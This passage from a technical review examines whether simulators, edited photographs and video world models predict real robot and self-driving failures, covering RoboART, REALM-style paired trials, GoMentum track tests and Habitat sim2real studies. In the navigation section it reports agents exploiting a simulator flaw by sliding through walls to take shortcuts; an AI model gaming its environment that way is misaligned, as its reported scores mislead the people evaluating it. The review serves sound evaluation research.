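Correlating the drops in score instead would require more real attempts. The nearly 800 pairs are spread over three VLAs, seven tasks and five perturbations, an average of fewer than eight per combination. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, a drop calculated from eight nominal and eight perturbed attempts is uncertain by about 0.34 either way, which is larger than most effects worth measuring.

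Averages for each perturbation would be more useful. If the 800 pairs are divided evenly, each perturbation has about 160 attempts. With as many nominal attempts for comparison, the average drop would be uncertain by about 0.08. This would be enough to check whether the most harmful factors in simulation are also the most harmful on the real arm, but not to measure a small effect of lighting.

RoboLab and MolmoSpaces compare their results with RoboArena, where laboratories run two policies against each other on real robots without telling the evaluators which is which. RoboLab ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. A random ordering of four policies would match RoboArena's one time in 24. Sorting the policies by the date of the papers that introduced them also gives this order: PaliGemma, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5. The agreement shows that the simulator's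 rankings reflect progress from one generation to the next, but they haven't yet been tested on policies that perform similarly.

Pearson r in the same comparison was only 0.68. This may be partly because RoboArena reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses between pairs of policies and have no fixed relation to success rates.

MolmoSpaces and RoboArena also agree closely on rank order for picking up objects, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things, the correlations were positive but much less certain. The real attempts did not take place in matching scenes, so these are not paired trials.

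Even the gap between two policies can depend on a detail of the nominal condition, such as the instruction's wording. When Kim and colleagues phrased the picking instruction with verbs common in DROID, the success rates of π0 and π0.5 were within 1 point of each other. With less familiar verbs, they were 14 points apart. A tester who used only one wording could conclude that π0.5, the newer model, was much better or that the two were nearly equal.

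### Policies that fail before any perturbation

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested seven VLA configurations in 68 simulated industrial scenarios, 20 of them nominal. The configurations were π0, OpenVLA, SmolVLA, two sizes of Octo, and GR00T N1.6 with and without further training. All seven failed every scenario, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68.

Octo-Small, the smallest of the seven policies, failed all seven scenarios with standard lighting and all three with low lighting. Its performance therefore did not drop, but such a result contains no information about the effect of lighting.

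*ROBOGATE* also grades policies with a confidence score out of 100 that rewards short attempts and avoiding collisions. The further-trained GR00T N1.6 received 49 points although it missed the object in every attempt. A low collision count matters for safety, but a combined score can make a useless policy look partly ready for factory use.

The same GR00T model had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on LIBERO tasks, which run in a different simulator. Kim attributes the failure to differences in rendering, physics and objects between the two simulators. Those causes are plausible, but so is a fault in the connection between simulator and policy. The scripted controller's perfect score shows that the scenarios are solvable, but not that the VLAs received suitable input, because a scripted controller can succeed without camera images. The paper describes the visual feed as one screen-captured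 image, whereas the GR00T model was trained on images from a front camera and a wrist camera. If the wrist view was missing, that alone could explain much of the failure, since π0.5 almost always failed in MolmoSpaces without its wrist view.

The other benchmarks limit this problem in different ways. REALM keeps its nominal tasks close to the DROID data and excludes GR00T N1.5 from its discussion of individual factors because the model's scores were so low. RoboLab leaves PaliGemma out of the perturbation tests for the same reason. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the results cover only policies that already cope with rendered images.

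A more active remedy is to train the policy on rendered images before testing it. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) turns a short video of a real room into a simulated scene and briefly trains each policy on a small set of simulated demonstrations, which can come from other rooms and tasks. This training made simulated results agree more closely with real ones. Over 600 real attempts, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83, and the correlation with RoboArena was 0.98.

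The extra training complicates robustness tests, because Jain and colleagues compare the retrained policy in simulation with the original policy on the real robot. This may be worthwhile for ranking policies, but it is riskier for a lighting test, because training on rendered images could also make the policy less sensitive to changes in rendered light. The performance drop in simulation would then shrink, while the real robot, still running the original network, would remain as sensitive as before.

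## RoboART: predicting failures from edited photographs

Testing in a simulator requires realistic scenes, which someone has to build, and a policy that can cope with rendered images. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by starting from photographs taken by the robot's own cameras. They developed their method, RoboART (Robotics Auto-Red-Teaming), at Google DeepMind. Red teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would. RoboART edits the photographs to show, for example, blue light or a person beside the table. It then estimates how often the policy would fail in those conditions, without having a real or simulated robot attempt the task in them.

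### From an edited image to a predicted success rate

The team starts with images from the first moment of ordinary episodes held out of the policy's training. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, makes four versions of each image from a written instruction, such as to turn the pink mat on the table blue. A vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, compares them with the original and picks the best. If none shows the requested change, the team discards the image. The tests used 100 edited images per condition.

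The vision-language model receives only a short version of the instruction, because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits. The full version also tells Imagen to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Without that requirement, the check may overlook unwanted changes, such as an object that has moved.

Inside the policy, a neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers use to choose an action. RoboART measures how far the embedding of an edited image lies from those of nominal images:

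s(o) = minᵢ [1 − φ(o) · φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)]

Here o is the edited image, the oᵢ are nominal images and φ maps an image to its embedding. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In the experiments, the team averaged the distances to the k nearest nominal images instead of using only the nearest.

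Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the edited image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and its two nearest nominal neighbours have (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the distances are 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04 and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The score is 0.04 with k = 1 and 0.22 with k = 2.

An image counts as an anomaly if its score is above a threshold τ. The team chooses τ so that the share of nominal images above it roughly equals the policy's known failure rate. With n held-out nominal images and a nominal success rate R, the rule is:

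τ = the score in position ⌈(n + 1)R⌉, counting from the smallest

The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 images and a success rate of 0.65, the position is 20 × 0.65 = 13, so τ is the 13th smallest score. This rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. It ensures that a new nominal image has at most a 35% chance of exceeding τ if it comes from the same distribution as the other 19.

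The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that score at or below the threshold τ. If τ is 0.10 and 70 of the 100 blue-lit images score higher, RoboART predicts 30% success under blue light.

The threshold makes the anomaly rate match the failure rate in the nominal condition, but the policy may still succeed on images that count as anomalies and fail on images that don't. The method works only if the two rates rise together as conditions change, which Majumdar and colleagues had to check on hardware.

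### Twelve conditions on a real arm

A Kuka arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera had to grasp an object chosen by the operator. The team trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with fixed lighting and a pink mat. Both were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. The hybrid policy could also pick a point for a conventional motion planner to reach, while the plain policy generated all of its movements. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials.

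The twelve changed conditions were three light colors (red, green and blue), three table backgrounds in the same colors, four distractors (a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop and a candle), a person close to the table, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts in each condition, for more than 500 in all.

Changing the height of the table cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The drop might well have surprised an engineer, since the training data included many object positions on the table. RoboART correctly predicted that the new height would reduce success far more than the person would. It also correctly predicted that coloured lights and backgrounds would moderately reduce the hybrid policy's success and that distractors would have little effect.

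The table shows the results across the twelve conditions. The mean error is the mean absolute error of the predicted success rates. For the last two rows, the team ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones.

| Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images, Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images, mean error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
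| Real images, Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images, mean error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Because each data point is a condition rather than a task, differences in task difficulty cannot inflate these correlations as they could in the Colosseum. The correlations are still imprecise, since with twelve independent conditions, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

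The conditions also fall into groups of similar changes. Suppose a tester predicts only that the table height will be worst, the six colour changes will tie for next, and the distractors and the person will tie for mildest. If the groups don't overlap in the actual results, this crude prediction gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. RoboART's correlation of 0.8 is therefore good evidence that it can separate broad kinds of change, but weak evidence that it can rank similar changes, such as blue and red light.

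### Whether the errors are small

Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of up to 0.19 as roughly within the noise of estimating a success rate from 20 trials. That is fair for a single condition but too lenient for an average over twelve conditions. If the predictions had matched the true success rates, chance in the 20 trials would have produced a mean error of at most about 0.09. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could measure, but the plain policy's 0.19 includes substantial prediction error.

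A mean error is also hard to judge without a simple guess to compare it with, such as the same success rate for every condition. Majumdar and colleagues do not report such a comparison. An invented set of real success rates, similar to the pattern they describe for the hybrid policy, shows what it might look like:

- 10% at the new table height;
- 20%, 30% and 40% under the colour changes, with two changes at each rate;
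- 60% with each of the four distractors and the person.

Guessing the nominal 65% for every condition would give a mean error of 0.24. The best single guess, 40%, would give 0.16, but a tester could find it only by running the real trials. RoboART's error of 0.10 would be lower than both. If the plain policy's rates had a similar spread, RoboART's error of 0.19 for that policy would beat only the nominal guess. RoboART would still be more useful for deciding which condition to examine first, because a single guess cannot rank the conditions.

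The accuracy also depends on k and the number of nominal images used for comparison. The team tried 15 combinations of these settings for the hybrid policy and 24 for the plain one.

| Policy | Correlation and error in the main result | Range of correlations | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.78 and 0.10 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Plain diffusion | 0.71 and 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.75 | 0.19 to 0.25 |

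The main results use settings close to the best for each policy. A developer with a new policy and no hardware results would not know which settings to choose and could easily get less accurate predictions. The two policies also needed different settings. The hybrid policy did best with many comparison images, whereas the plain one benefited from fewer images or a larger k.

### Edited images and the anomaly detector

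RoboART's predictions can be wrong because an edited photograph doesn't look like the real condition or because an anomaly isn't the same as a failure. Running the detector on real photographs removes the editing problem, but it made the predictions for the hybrid policy worse. This suggests that poor edits weren't the main source of error for that policy.

The real images did worse partly because the team had only about 20 per condition, compared with 100 edited ones, so the anomaly rate computed from them is noisier. But noise probably doesn't account for all of the 0.20 error, so the detector seems to be imperfect even on real images. The edited images may have done better partly by luck, or because errors in the edits happened to cancel errors in the detector.

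The team also had to adjust the anomaly threshold for the plain policy on real images. The usual threshold marked most images from the changed conditions as anomalies, so they reset it as if the nominal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. They suggest that the usual threshold was unreliable because it came from only 70 nominal images, while the policy's embedding contains more than 264,000 numbers. That is reasonable, but a developer who had never run the robot under the changed conditions might not have realised that the threshold needed correcting.

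The edits differed from the real conditions in several ways. Imagen was told to adjust the shadows for coloured light, but the edited shadows did not change as real ones would. For the overhead camera, it was told to tint only the bottom half of the image. The edited images resemble the effect of a colour filter more than that of a lamp, so good predictions for these conditions don't show that the method can handle hard shadows or glare.

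Imagen also edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added trash can might have a different shape or position in each view. That inconsistency, which a real trash can would not produce, could confuse a policy that combines the two views.

In the real trials, the distractors partly hid other objects, but the edited test images left out this difficulty. The published instruction for the trash can says that it must not "modify or occlude any of the objects on the pink mat", and the one for the candle has a similar rule. The mismatch probably mattered little here, since the real distractors had only a mild effect on the hybrid policy. But a policy that struggles with partly hidden objects could pass the edited test and fail on the robot.

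For the table-height edit, the team first recoloured the mat and then zoomed in on the table to imitate a different distance from the camera, so some of the predicted drop may have come from the colour. A different table height also requires the gripper to stop at a different level, and a zoom cannot reproduce that change in movement. RoboART's warning about the table was correct, but this doesn't show that it identified the cause of the real failures.

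Predictions based only on the first image of an episode can also miss later problems, such as the arm blocking the camera's view or the object slipping from the gripper. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in an episode, which would help with the blocked view. No image edit can show a change in an object's mass if its appearance stays the same.

### Collecting data in the predicted weak conditions

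Even a rough prediction can be useful if it tells engineers where to collect more training data. RoboART predicted that the hybrid policy would do worst under blue light, with a blue table background, and at the new table height. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these three conditions, which took roughly an hour per condition. They then continued training the policy on 80% original and 20% new data.

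Success rates in the three conditions rose to between two and seven times their earlier levels, and nominal performance also improved. A success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts at about 14% or less, so in the condition with the largest relative gain, the policy had failed at least about 86% of the time.

Success also rose two- to fivefold under the other coloured lights and backgrounds, for which the team had collected no new data. This makes the value of the predictions harder to judge. If data from blue scenes helps in red and green ones, data from red scenes might have helped just as much. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the same amount of new data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the predictions to choose them.

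A later paper, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the weakest condition is not always the best one to collect data for. It compares several ways to allocate a fixed number of new demonstrations. A "greedy" strategy assigns them all to the factor with the lowest success rate. The paper's own method trains policies with different amounts of data for each factor or pair of factors, fits a curve to the results, and allocates the new demonstrations where the curve predicts the largest gain.

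With 100 extra demonstrations in simulation, success averaged 66.9% over five tasks with the curves, 58.5% with the greedy strategy and 55.4% when the budget was spread evenly. On one task, pulling a cube with a tool, the greedy strategy reached only 62.5%, compared with 78.5% for the even spread. If a condition is difficult because the task itself is harder there, more demonstrations may help little. RoboART chose three conditions instead of one, which is less extreme but has the same weakness.

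Zha and colleagues, who include Majumdar, also built the curves without measuring success, using the similarity between embeddings of training images and images from the target scenes. On a real arm, this version picked the same factors as the original for two tasks, folding a towel and putting a computer mouse in a drawer. Curves based on measured success were slightly more accurate. The result supports using distance between embeddings to guide data collection, but it provides no further evidence for the editing step because the target images were not edited.

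### From one image to a whole episode

Two RoboART researchers also worked on a successor that predicts whole episodes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edited an overhead photograph, then used a version of the video model Veo 2 to create matching views for the robot's other three cameras. A second version of Veo predicted the next images from the robot's planned movements. The policy responded to those images, and the cycle repeated for eight seconds. People then watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

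This is an example of a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. It addresses RoboART's reliance on first images and is meant to keep the camera views consistent. Instead of an anomaly rate, it generates a video of the robot attempting the task, so a tester can see what went wrong. In one video, the robot was told to move an unfamiliar pink brush but reached for a banana.

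The team checked the system with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. For the changed scenes, they recreated the edited photographs as closely as they could with real objects. The four changes were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that the soft toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar object most, and this held in the real trials.

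The MMRV across the kinds of change was 0.06, and the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The predicted order was nearly right, but with only four points, chance alone could produce a correlation that strong. Predicted success was lower than real success in both ordinary and changed scenes. The study supports using the video model to rank broad kinds of change, but not to predict a success rate. It did not test lighting, where RoboART's edits were least realistic.

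The team also searched for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The robot did the same things when the team staged the scenes with real props. Generated videos can therefore reveal a real hazard before anyone is at risk, but we can't tell from selected examples how often such warnings are false alarms.

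### Video models in 2026

Several newer world models agree closely with real robots in comparisons of policies or tasks. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, with 20 real trials per policy, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. None of these figures measures whether a model ranks perturbation factors correctly.

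They also allow large errors in individual success rates. In *ProWorld*, the line fitted to the results implies that a policy with 10% real success would score about 26% in the generated videos. After the team added examples of failure to the training data, the figure fell to about 19%. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise found that the models it used for comparison often overestimated success. The Veo system underestimated it, so testers can't apply the same correction to every video model.

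Overestimates matter most when a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of similar scenes that differed in the position, orientation or size of something. The pairs were chosen so that a policy succeeded clearly less often in one scene than in the other. In 95.2% of comparisons on the simulated two-arm tasks, the world models understated the difference in success rate.

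The reference for this test was a conventional simulator, so the percentage does not directly measure errors about real robots. The team also chose only pairs with a clear difference, which made a world model more likely to understate the difference than overstate it. The test can reveal missed failures, but not how often a world model wrongly predicts a failure after a harmless change. Even so, a model that reproduces a policy's average success well may be a poor guide to the conditions in which the policy fails.

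*StressDream* (2026) addresses this optimism by steering a video model towards plausible failures that ordinary generation often misses. This could help an engineer decide which situations to test on the robot. It cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the videos are deliberately skewed towards failures.

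## Simulated failures repeated on real objects, robots and a test track

The Veo team used real props to test whether some of its predicted hazards would happen. Around 2020, researchers were already trying to reproduce failures from conventional simulators on a vehicle test track, in a photo studio and with a small robot in a laboratory. The systems they tested are now dated, but later studies still build on their methods.

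### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln car running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car carried cameras, satellite positioning and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Apollo detected obstacles from the LiDAR data, so the study is only indirect evidence about camera images.

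The team built a simulated copy of the GoMentum Station test track in California from laser scans and photographs. They then described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language that lets a tester give a range for each quantity instead of a single value. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops part-way and walks on. Three quantities vary at random:

- how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds);
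- how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres);
- how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 seconds).

A search tool called VerifAI drew values from these ranges, ran each case in the simulator and calculated a safety margin:

ρ = minₜ dist(t) − 2.5 m

Here dist(t) is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian at time t. A case is unsafe if ρ is below zero. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so "unsafe" covers close passes as well as collisions. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe.

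Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were marginal (safe, but close to unsafe cases in timing and distances), and two were safe with only safe cases around them. The team left out a group of unsafe cases with long waiting times because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and a person started the platform by hand when a countdown ended.

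The table counts all 23 track runs.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 (false alarms) | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (miss) | 14 | 15 |

Simulation predicted that 8 of the 23 track runs would be unsafe, but 3 of those 8 (37.5%) were safe, making them false alarms. It predicted that the other 15 would be safe, but 1 of them (6.7%) was unsafe. That miss was one of only six unsafe runs on the track, or 17% of them. The Wilson intervals are wide, at 14% to 69% for the 37.5% and 1% to 30% for the 6.7%. The true uncertainty is larger still because the 23 runs repeat only seven cases.

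Some of the false alarms may come from how the track tests were staged. The dummy was started by hand, so its timing would have varied a little each time, and four runs of the same unsafe case ranged from a collision to a gap of more than 6 metres. The simulator was also imperfect. When the team re-simulated several runs using the timings recorded on the track, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one.

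The miss occurred in a marginal case, where the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. One of the two safest cases had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, so the simulated distance could not have predicted the miss. The only hint was that cases with similar timing had failed.

Only one of the six unsafe runs was a failure of vision. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the other five to planning, mainly because the software kept switching between yielding and driving on, and the fifth to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

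### A small car in 2025

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made a similar comparison with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They ran every course in both simulation and reality, regardless of the simulated result. They tested two driving systems. One used a neural network, trained on real images from one of the rooms, to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with a LiDAR-type depth sensor and planned a path around them.

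The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives through the real room while a computer inserts virtual obstacles into its live sensor data. The table shows the number of failed runs.

| System and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
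| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All five simulated failures were false alarms, and none of the seven real failures occurred in simulation. If the team had tested the real car only on the course that failed in simulation, they would have learned that the simulator was too pessimistic, but not that it was too optimistic about two other combinations of system and course.

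To find out why the LiDAR system failed, the team gave the system's planner the exact obstacle positions. All eight runs then succeeded, both in reality and in simulation, so the fault lay in perception. The camera system probably failed in simulation because the rendered images looked so different from its training images. In the unfamiliar room, the real floor, lane markings and busy background caused it to make errors, but their simulated versions did not.

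Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's rendering was not fully photorealistic, and more realistic rendering might have done better. There were also too few courses for the totals to give a reliable estimate of how often simulators are wrong. The mixed-reality result is encouraging for tests that edit real images, because virtual obstacles were good enough here when the background and the sensor were real.

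### Rendered objects and real photographs

Restaging a scene is much easier when the system only has to name an object in a picture. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) presented *3DB*, a tool that renders a 3D model of an object many times while varying chosen factors, and records which images a classifier gets wrong. They used it on ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

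Changing the pose hardly affected accuracy on symmetrical objects such as a tennis ball but made a large difference for a drill. The renderer also records which part of the object each pixel shows, so the team could calculate accuracy for views of each part. The network recognized a mug less often when its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate mugs with coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

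The background also affected accuracy, which, averaged over the objects, was a fifth as high in front of a grey pier as in a factory yard. The network recognized the mug most often against plain skies and fields and least often indoors and in cities, where mugs are more common but there is more clutter. Some errors appeared only when two factors changed together. For example, the network usually recognized an orange at double size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene.

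Each background image also served as the light source for the object, so changing the background changed the lighting too. Some of the apparent effect of background may therefore be due to lighting. The tool can also simulate different times of day, but the paper reports no accuracy figures for them.

To test the simulated results physically, the team modelled a studio room and rendered scanned objects in it in different positions and orientations. For each object, they picked five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated each scene in the real studio, using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera view to help them line up the object. In 85% of cases, the network was either right about both the photograph and the rendering or wrong about both.

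Because half the renderings were errors, the 85% agreement is the average of the share of simulated errors that recurred on the real objects and the share of simulated successes that recurred. Neither share can exceed 100%, so at least 70% of the simulated errors recurred. Agreement was better for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl and the sandal than for the hammer and the drill, probably because shiny metal is hard to render.

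The photographs tested only changes in the object's pose and position. The team reproduced the studio's lighting in the simulator but did not vary it, and did not photograph the objects against the other backgrounds. The check therefore supports the findings about pose much more strongly than those about background or light.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

A moving robot can also fail because it has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found such a flaw in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and ran nine trained navigation policies in both the room and its simulated copy. Each policy made 45 attempts in each setting, 810 runs in all.

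To measure agreement, they introduced the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC):

SRCC = Pearson r of (s₁, t₁), …, (sₙ, tₙ)

Here sᵢ is the average score of agent i in simulation and tᵢ is its average score on the real robot. Each point represents one agent, so a high SRCC supports the claim that a simulator ranks systems correctly, but not that it ranks conditions correctly. Kadian and colleagues did not vary the light, but they did test a poorer scan of the room. Removing 5% of the small triangles that make up the room's simulated surfaces lowered the SRCC by 23%.

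With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, and the simulator recorded each step as a straight line even if the line passed through an obstacle. Agents learned to use this to take shortcuts, which failed in reality because the real robot stops when it touches a wall.

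Across a larger set of simulated homes, turning sliding off lowered the average score of the three agents trained with sliding from 0.61 to 0.34. The average for the six agents trained without sliding fell less, from 0.63 to 0.46. These are averages of published scores for success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives full credit only for reaching the goal by the shortest route.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The highest SRCC came with sliding off and no movement error. The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores.

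| Measure | Competition settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean absolute error in SPL | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Retuning improved both the ranking and the accuracy of the simulated scores. But the team used the same real runs to choose the settings and to measure the improvement, which tends to overstate it. With nine agents, even a correlation of 0.844 obtained without tuning would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97.

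Turning sliding off makes physical sense because the real robot doesn't slide. Setting movement error to zero is less convincing, since real robots never move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their error model did not match the actual robot. Testing new agents in a different room would show whether the retuned settings still work.

### Matching the simulator to the robot

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) later applied the SRCC to pretrained visual representations in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. These are networks that learn from large collections of images or video and then give a robot policy a compact description of what its camera sees. The study compared five of them on pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. The coefficient between the real results and scores from CortexBench,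 an existing simulated benchmark, was −0.475, meaning that representations and tasks that scored well in the benchmark tended to do worse on the real robots.

The team then built simulations that resembled their own robots, objects and camera positions, and used the same number of demonstrations as in the real training. They tested the final version of each policy instead of the one that scored best in simulation, because finding the best version on a real robot would take too many trials. The coefficient rose to 0.895. The team made all these changes at once and also changed some of the tasks, so the study cannot show which change mattered most.

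This coefficient has the same name as the one in the navigation study but measures something different. Each point is one representation on one task, so differences in task difficulty raise the correlation, as they did in the Colosseum. If we subtract each task's average from the published scores, it falls from 0.895 to about 0.66. The simulation was still useful for choosing a representation, since VC-1 Base had the best average in simulation and was also the best on the real robots.

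For these four tasks, Silwal and colleagues trained separate policies on simulated and real demonstrations. On the real robots, none of the five simulation-trained policies ever reached the target position or picked up the bottle, although their simulated success rates on these tasks were 70% to 97%. The same simulation could help researchers choose a visual network yet fail to predict how a particular policy would do on the robot. REALM's paired trials avoid this ambiguity because the same networks ran in both settings.

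### Why confirmed failures reveal little about misses

A team that finds 20 failures in simulation and reproduces 15 of them on a robot can conclude that a quarter were false alarms. It still doesn't know how many real failures the simulation missed, because those occur in scenes where the simulated robot succeeded, which the team never restaged. In the two-by-two table for the test track, this would leave the bottom row blank.

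The bottom row matters because most simulated cases are usually safe. Of Fremont and colleagues' 1,294 cases, about 26 were unsafe in simulation and 1,268 were safe. If 62.5% of the unsafe cases were unsafe in reality, that would be about 16 real failures. If 1% of the safe cases were unsafe in reality, there would be about 13 more real failures that did not appear in simulation.

The observed miss rate of 6.7% would mean about 85 missed failures, but that figure is probably too high because ten of the 15 safe runs came from marginal cases, which the team picked for being close to failing. The other five runs were all safe, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 43%.

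Measuring a low miss rate takes many real test runs. If n runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs. At GoMentum, eight people spent half a day setting up and another half a day completing about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs of one scenario at one intersection would take 12 days.

False alarms are easier to reduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing case in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them. This should remove many failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. But it cannot find a failure that none of the three reproduces, and it may discard a real one that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

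Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of vehicle testing at several companies, also reported that evidence from simulation does not always carry over to deployed vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94% included some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. If a study checks only whether simulated images look realistic, an engineer cannot learn from it whether the simulator finds failures that also occur in real tests.

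A team with few real runs could divide them among simulated failures, their safe neighbours and a random sample of the remaining safe cases. The neighbours are worth including because the only miss at GoMentum was one of them. The random sample lets the team estimate the overall miss rate, but the estimate would apply only to the factors that the scenario varies. The GoMentum scenario varied the pedestrian's timing and stopping point, so its table could not have included a failure caused by low sun or a wet road.

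## LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG: training on the perturbations

Engineers often use the same software to test a policy and to make its training data. If a policy trains under a simulator's coloured lamps and then scores better under other coloured lamps from the same simulator, it may have learned only how that simulator renders coloured light.

This kind of training comes from domain randomization. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as re-rendering the same movement under random textures and lighting, so that a single demonstration covers many appearances. Tobin and colleagues helped establish it in 2017 as a way to make networks trained in simulation work in the real world. The hope is that a policy trained on enough different renderings will handle the real world as one more variation.

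An invented example shows what happens when the same generator also supplies the test.

| Policy | Training data | Success under simulated lamps | Success under real lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary demonstrations | 60% | 40% |
| B | The same demonstrations, plus copies under simulated lamps | 90% | 45% |
| C | Demonstrations from many real rooms | 70% | 60% |

The simulator correctly ranks both B and C above A, but it shows B gaining 30 points over A when the real gain is 5. It also ranks B above C, although C is 15 points better under real lamps. It can also rank the conditions wrongly, because coloured light now looks harmless for B compared with factors that B's training left out.

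Similarly, the image classifier trained on altered colour saturation became almost unaffected by the saturation filter but was barely more stable on real video.

### LIBERO-Plus before and after training

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested policies with and without training on perturbed data. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. Each variant changes one of seven factors: the layout of the objects, the scene camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, or image noise such as blur and fog.

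The team started with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of its trial policies could solve, so the scores come from a deliberately difficult selection. The benchmark's five difficulty levels also differ from severity as defined here. They depend on how many of four reference policies solved a variant, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. By definition, those four policies therefore succeed less often at each higher level, however strong the physical change is.

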